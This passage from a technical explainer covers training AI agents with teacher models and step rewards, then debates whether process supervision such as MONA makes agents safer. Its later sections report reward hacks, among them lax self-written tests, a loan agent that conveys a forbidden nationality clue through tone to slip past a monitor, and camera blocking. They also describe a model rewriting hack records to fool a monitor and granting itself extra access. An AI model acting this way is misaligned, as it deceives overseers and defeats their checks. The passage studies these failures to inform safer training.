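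Zhao and Yu then corrected the teacher before using it. They fine-tuned it to give the same scores without seeing a successful ending as it would have given with that ending in its context.

| | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher acting alone | 63.1% | 33.5% | 32.0% |
| Untrained student | 43.4% | 33.7% | 28.0% |
| Student with the original teacher | 65.8% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
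| Student with a teacher fine-tuned on its own successful endings | 76.8% | 46.7% | 41.0% |
| Student with the repaired teacher | 81.9% | 55.9% | 47.8% |

A large part of the gain came from fine-tuning the teacher on its own successes in the usual way (fourth row). Teaching it to take the ending into account when scoring added another 5 to 9 points. The repair also worked without a larger teacher. When the four-billion-parameter model served as its own teacher, the original scores barely changed the WebShop and ScienceWorld results, but the repaired scores raised them to 58.1% and 42.4%. The repair required environments that could restart from any point and 19,200 extra attempts by the teacher.

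The student's written reasoning can also distort the scores. In *Muted Distillation* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a teacher with 397 billion parameters trained a four-billion-parameter student to answer questions about US Treasury documents. The student's output grew from 24,400 to 36,000 tokens per attempt, while the teacher used only 19,900. With the student's reasoning in its context, the teacher became more likely to continue with words such as "wait" and less likely to correct the action that followed.

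The researchers hid the reasoning from the teacher and trained only on the student's visible output. The student's attempts shrank to 15,600 tokens, and its accuracy was 37.7%, compared with 35.0% for ordinary distillation. On spreadsheet tasks, the same change more than halved the output and raised accuracy from 55.5% to 60.3%.

### When the teacher's scores are unreliable

A student can reach situations that the teacher would rarely create. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) shows this problem in a simple navigation task where the teacher and student initially head for different targets. The teacher's feedback was reliable near its own usual path but became noisier farther away. A coding agent can leave the teacher's usual path with one early edit, because that edit can change every later test result and error message. The teacher may also score a step confidently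 and still be wrong. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) points out that confidence measures how certain the teacher is, not whether it is correct.

Zhao and Yu's experiment shows that a teacher can give bad scores even when it can still work out what to do next. Developers who respond by keeping attempts short or close to the teacher's path may be fixing the wrong problem. In the tests, three such methods gave results similar to ordinary distillation overall, while the repaired teacher beat them in all twelve combinations of teacher, student and environment.

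A stronger teacher doesn't guarantee that the student will score higher. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared several teachers and found that results depended on whether a teacher's token scores separated the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. Men and colleagues tested teachers in an artificial world where agents combine items by recipe. An ideal teacher gave steadier updates than GRPO, but a teacher that had learned different recipes could damage the student's existing knowledge without fully replacing it.

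In November 2026, Yang and colleagues tested whether a large disagreement between teacher and student predicts that a turn will lead to failure. Across 28,952 turns from 6,400 attempts, they measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a turn followed by failure has a larger disagreement than a turn followed by success. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Later outcome | Teacher–student disagreement | Change in support for the correct answer |
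|---|---|---|
| The attempt fails | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| The attempt uses up its turns | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| The agent repeats a tool call | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Disagreement predicted trouble no better than chance. The last column shows how much a turn changed the probability the student gave to the correct answer, in either direction. Small changes predicted trouble better than disagreement did, though still only modestly well. This signal had an advantage in the comparison, because the researchers needed the correct answer to calculate it.

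Despite this result, the teacher's scores are still useful for training, since ordinary distillation had raised the same student's accuracy from 33.0% to 40.8%. A teacher can favor a better token even if its scores don't predict whether the attempt will succeed. Yang and colleagues raised accuracy further, to 45.4%, by adjusting training based on how much each turn changed the support for the correct answer. A version that applied reverse KL at every turn reached 43.3%, so measuring progress probably accounts for only about two points of the gain.

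### Is a teacher a verifier?

A teacher that scores tokens is a verifier in the broad sense, because it turns an attempt into a reward, but it measures how closely the student resembles the teacher, not whether the student succeeds. Suppose a teacher fixes 60% of the bugs it attempts. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities exactly would have a reverse KL of zero, the best possible value, and would also fix about 60%. A correct but unusual fix can get negative scores, while a wrong fix that the teacher would have written may get almost no penalty.

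Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", meaning that a low value always corresponds to behaviour that the teacher model assigns high probability. This makes it hard for the student to score well with nonsense, but it doesn't stop the student from copying the teacher's flaws. If the teacher tends to write code that handles only the tested cases, the student can score well by doing the same.

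Distillation also tends to bring the student's performance close to the teacher's. In Zhao and Yu's experiments, excluding one teacher that rarely completed a purchase in WebShop, students with an unrepaired teacher ended on average within a percentage point of the teacher's success rate. But a student can outperform its teacher. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a 27-billion-parameter student whose reasoning was hidden from the teacher scored 53.9% on the Treasury questions, compared with the teacher's 50.9%.

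Distillation still requires a check on results to establish that the teacher is worth copying. Zhao and Yu used either a vote among the teacher's attempts or a language model judge to decide which endings counted as successful. The choice made a large difference in ScienceWorld, where the student scored 50.3% with the judge but only 39.5% with the vote. Using the true task reward instead gave the best results in ALFWorld (85.9%) and WebShop (65.0%), but in ScienceWorld it gave 49.0%, slightly less than the judge.

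### Adding the outcome reward

Developers can use a teacher's scores together with outcome rewards. Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *ATOD*, add the two for each token:

advantage = κ × w × log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability) + ρ × GRPO advantage

The weight w is larger for turns where the student's predictions differ from the teacher's or are uncertain. During training, κ falls and ρ rises, so training relies more on the teacher at first and more on results later. Suppose w is 1 and a token has a teacher score of +0.69, but the attempt failed and has a GRPO advantage of −0.58. With κ at 1 and ρ at 0.2 early in training, the token's combined score is +0.57. Once κ is 0.2 and ρ is 1, it is −0.44.

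The table shows average success on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of questions that require searches:

| Student's parameters | Untrained | GRPO | Distillation | ATOD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 6.7% | 33.2% | 67.7% | 70.6% | 68.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 15.6% | 40.3% | 64.9% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| 4 billion | 19.2% | 68.9% | 68.1% | 71.1% | 68.9% |

The teacher helped the two smaller students a great deal. The smallest had solved fewer than 1% of ALFWorld tasks before training, so GRPO had almost no successes to learn from. The four-billion-parameter student did as well with outcome rewards alone as its 30-billion-parameter teacher. All the teachers had learned these tasks through GRPO, so distillation passed on abilities they had learned from outcome rewards.

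ATOD's lead of 2.9 to 6.7 points over distillation is less certain. Judging by the success rates, ALFWorld and WebShop each seem to have had only 128 test tasks, and Tan and colleagues report a single score for each. Keeping κ and ρ constant lowered average success on these two benchmarks from 83.9% to 74.1%, but almost two-thirds of that drop came from the smallest student on WebShop.

SDAR, from *Self-Distilled Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), combines GRPO with self-distillation. The teacher is the student model with a "skill", a short guide to the kind of task, added to its context. The guide may be irrelevant, or the teacher may misuse it, so SDAR relies more on the teacher's approval of a token than on its disapproval. It multiplies each token's distillation term by a weight between 0 and 1. A token with a score of +0.69 gets a weight of 0.97, while one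 with a score of −3.0 gets a weight near 0.

| ALFWorld success | GRPO | Self-distillation | Both, without SDAR's weights | SDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 28.1% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2% | 32.8% | 80.4% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.1% | 14.1% | 32.0% | 53.9% |

Self-distillation alone did far worse than GRPO, and on the search questions it reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 31.7% to zero. SDAR improved on GRPO by 7 points on these questions, but most of that gain came from one of the seven question sets, where GRPO had scored far below the untrained model.

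In Tan and colleagues' own tests, SDAR didn't reliably beat GRPO. With the smallest student, SDAR's average success rate was 25.4%, compared with 33.2% for GRPO. The rates were 41.9% and 40.3% with the middle student, and 64.4% and 68.9% with the largest.

A later method, *PCSD* (Lv, Wei and colleagues, 2026), bases each token's weight on the teacher's scores for several neighbouring tokens, because a single score can be unreliable even when the teacher is better overall. With one student model, its ALFWorld score was 15.6 points above GRPO's and 6.2 above SDAR's. With another, the leads were 13.3 and 5.5 points. SDAR therefore led GRPO by 9.4 and 7.8 points, the same gaps that Lu and colleagues found for two of their models. Lv and colleagues probably reused those scores, so their results don't independently confirm SDAR's gains.

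A student that already succeeds fairly often may learn more from outcome rewards than from a much larger teacher. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the four-billion-parameter student answered 13.2% of the Treasury questions correctly before training. Outcome rewards raised this to 42.4%, compared with 35.0% for ordinary distillation and 37.7% for distillation with the reasoning hidden. On spreadsheet tasks, distillation with the reasoning hidden did best at 60.3%, followed by outcome rewards at 57.7% and ordinary distillation at 55.5%.

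## Does supervising the process make an agent safer?

Step rewards and teachers can make an agent more capable, but some researchers want to supervise the process because they expect it to make agents safer. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) made this case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* while at Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant.

People may trust a system because it has done well on similar tasks, or because they understand why each part of it should work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its plan and its modules. Outcome training provides only a record of good results. It strengthens whatever raises the measured result, and the measure can't fully distinguish good work from work that only looks good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that a capable enough system will eventually tamper with the measurement if that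 is easier than doing the task.

If the agent earns reward only for steps that people understand and endorse, a step that serves only to fool the final check earns nothing. An overseer of the invoicing agent would approve of opening the paging module and disapprove of searching for a copy of the project's real fix, whereas both routes earn the same reward under the hidden tests. Process supervision could also help with tasks whose results arrive too late for training, such as predicting a policy's effects decades ahead.

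### How well the premises hold

There is good evidence that outcome rewards can reinforce methods that nobody would approve of, such as the shortcuts in the Qwen Team's run without a monitor. But the policy has to find a shortcut that works across many tasks first, and Zhang's small models never learned to exploit leaky Python tests.

The argument also assumes that people can divide a task into steps that make sense separately. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of a literature review, in which a researcher clarifies the question, searches for studies, checks each study's design and combines the ones that pass. Fixing a bug is about as easy to divide. Other tasks are harder, and Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that systems trained end to end outperformed structured systems for vision and language. They call outcome training an "attractor" because a developer can almost always raise a chosen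 metric by training every part of a system towards it. The parts then no longer have clear separate roles. Many recipes for training software agents also grade only the outcome.

Endorsing an agent's steps doesn't remove the pressure to cheat if training also rewards the outcome, as most methods that reward steps do. The agent then gains most from steps that look good and raise the final score, whether or not they are honest. The assumption that endorsement removes this pressure is the weakest premise in the argument that supervising the process makes an agent safer.

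### Optimising one step at a time

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to remove that pressure. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The training is short-sighted because it ignores any reward that a step might bring later. The approval is far-sighted because an overseer, either a person or a model, estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The two methods value a step differently:

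ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for the step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA: reward for the step + overseer's approval

Suppose an agent writes tests for a function and then writes the function, which those same tests grade. The overseer can see whether the tests are correct but has trouble judging whether they cover enough cases. With invented numbers, the agent's choice of tests looks like this:

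| | Thorough tests | Lax tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's score for the tests | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Expected reward for the function | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| What ordinary training maximizes | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| What MONA maximizes when the agent writes the tests | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training reinforces the lax tests because they make the next step easier. Farquhar and colleagues call this a multi-step reward hack, meaning one that takes at least two steps, none of which earns the reward alone. To apply MONA, the software splits each recorded attempt into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward if it isn't already included, and runs the usual update.

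The researchers ran an experiment of this kind with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a sorting task, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned a lower training reward but did better on separate, thorough tests. Both agents received the same reward for each step, so the difference came from whether the reward for the function influenced the choice of tests. The result shows that the mechanism works, but not how often it would matter in practice, because the researchers had told the model to program badly to leave room for improvement.

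### Loan decisions with a forbidden clue

In a second experiment, the agent reviewed invented loan applications. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality (accept if Welsh, reject if English) but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The agent first summarised the application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one.

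An agent that ignores nationality and goes by cash flow can average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

An agent that knows the nationality can average a reward of 1. The ordinary agent averaged well above 0.4, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent had learned to describe the finances of English applicants more negatively and to use that tone when making the decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its reward fell sharply. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its reward. These results held over five runs of each method.

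In one version, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the agent earned more by mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone, so the penalty wasn't needed to make it hide nationality. Farquhar and colleagues think that the model already tended not to mention nationality and that this tendency shaped which strategies it found.

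### What MONA costs

The drop in reward from 1 to 0.4 in the loan experiment is no real loss, because the designers didn't want decisions based on nationality. If the outcome reward were trustworthy, the same drop would mean a less capable agent. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems and advise better monitoring first.

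An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. The researchers prove that if the approval for each step accurately reflects how well an expert would do from the resulting position, a perfectly optimised agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it compares all the available steps and takes the one with the best prospects. The proof depends on accurate foresight, which is hard to achieve.

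Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of poor foresight in a small grid game. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent had to optimise over more steps to learn the task, which also made it more likely to discover the camera trick. Even with large errors, a range of step counts still allowed good play without cheating, but a developer who doesn't know what the hack looks like can't tell where that range ends.

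Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval in this game with approval from a simple trained classifier:

| Training | Blocks the camera | Plays as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original project's published data. Heath trained the third agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Longer training might have improved its play or brought the cheating back. An agent that fails most of the time also has few chances to cheat.

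Developers might try to improve the overseer's foresight by showing it what happens next. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to influence the frozen model through tone, and nationality again affected the decisions. Step scores based on continuations, as in Math-Shepherd and VinePPO, may help the agent learn, but they bring back the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

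### Can the agent fool the overseer?

The main objection to process supervision is that an overseer who approves steps is also a verifier, so an agent can learn to get approval for steps that don't deserve it. Policies in earlier experiments did this by padding their explanations or running useless commands.

MONA removes only part of the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues show that an agent trained with MONA gains nothing by setting up a future reward, but it still gains by influencing the approval of its current step, for instance by making a bad action sound promising. MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits into one step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The agent could still find a longer hack by accident or bring one from earlier training.

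The researchers reply that hacks within one step are usually easier to detect. This is reasonable when a step is a single command, but much less so when it is a 400-line patch, which is about as hard to judge as the final result. Developers would have to make steps small enough for the overseer to understand, but small steps are harder to connect to the larger goal.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Mythos Preview, describes how well a monitor of whole attempts detects disguised reward hacks. The monitor reliably detected about 90% of the reward hacks in a test. Mythos Preview then rewrote records of the detected hacks to make them look less suspicious. After one rewrite, the monitor still caught every hack often enough for it to count as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40%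 of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the 50-edit test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. A developer who used the monitor's verdicts as a reward would put a similar kind of pressure on the monitor.

After Mythos Preview took destructive shortcuts and gave itself extra access rights during early internal use, Anthropic added training environments that reward the model only for avoiding such behaviour. Completing the task earns no reward, so the model has no reason to look for less visible ways to do the same things.

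### Scoring actions and scoring written reasoning

An agent's actions change its environment, so training a policy not to delete files protects the files regardless of why the policy stops deleting them. Many agents also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Penalizing a stated plan to cheat may teach the policy not to cheat, or it may only teach the policy to stop stating the plan. The latter is worse than not penalizing the plan at all, because the cheating continues and the developer loses a warning of it.

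In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that reading a model's chain of thought is a useful but imperfect way to notice an intention to misbehave. They warn that this method may be fragile and ask developers to consider how training decisions affect it.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. Better base models and some design changes also let models reason more without writing it down. OpenAI calls both measurements imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can follow a model, but expects monitoring to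 become harder as models improve. Keeping graders away from the reasoning may therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

Some training can make reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) studied three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, one of them through training against a monitor. They added a training stage that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's own output, without using a monitor. All three models became easier to monitor. The added stage also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not become less useful.

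### How Anthropic exposed reasoning to graders

Anthropic (2025) stated in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card that it had still not trained on the model's chain of thought. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected environments covered computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Separately, filters with access to the reasoning had helped select some of the data for supervised fine-tuning.

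Showing an agent's reasoning to a grader doesn't always affect the reward. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total gives the same score with or without the reasoning. But in some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which score a whole text, so it could easily have affected their scores.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it's plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The model did just as well on mathematics problems when Anthropic paraphrased its reasoning, which suggests that it wasn't hiding information in the wording. On a test of carrying out a side task in secret, the model succeeded in 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The new model was also more capable overall, so the error may not explain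 the increase. Anthropic judged the overall risk from the model very low, but wrote that its process errors reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research criticizes the repetition more than the damage. It counts two earlier incidents. A different error had exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of training, and graders had seen Opus 4's reasoning because Anthropic apparently hadn't decided whether to prevent this. Redwood argues that the first technical error should have led to checks that would have caught the next one.

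A simple check would have been to read 100 random examples of what the graders received. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance of missing the problem would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood Research also suggests changing only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and seeing whether the reward changes. It estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

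Redwood Research praises Anthropic for disclosing the problem and accepts that the company's safety case doesn't depend much on reading the model's reasoning. One author guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, mainly because of other parts of their training. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to keep reasoning away from graders than of how much harm results when graders see it.

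### What would have to be true

Process supervision can make agents safer only if overseers can recognise a harmful step before its consequences appear. They could probably spot a command that deletes another team's files, but would find it harder to spot one harmful design choice among hundreds in a large program. Training would also have to prevent later rewards from influencing earlier steps, or limit that influence to fewer steps than a hack requires. Most current training methods for software agents don't meet this second condition, because they use step rewards to help the agent earn the outcome reward. These methods may produce better agents, but the argument that process supervision makes agents safer doesn't apply to them.

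The approval would also have to remain accurate as the policy adapts to it. Developers can check this only with evidence kept out of training, which is a strong reason to keep the agent's written reasoning out as well. Finally, the loss of performance would have to be small enough for competing developers to accept. The MONA experiments used two-step tasks and a small grid, so they provide little evidence of how much performance an agent that takes hundreds of steps would lose. It would be more informative to train the same coding agent with and without MONA in environments with known loopholes, then count how many tasks each version solves without using them.
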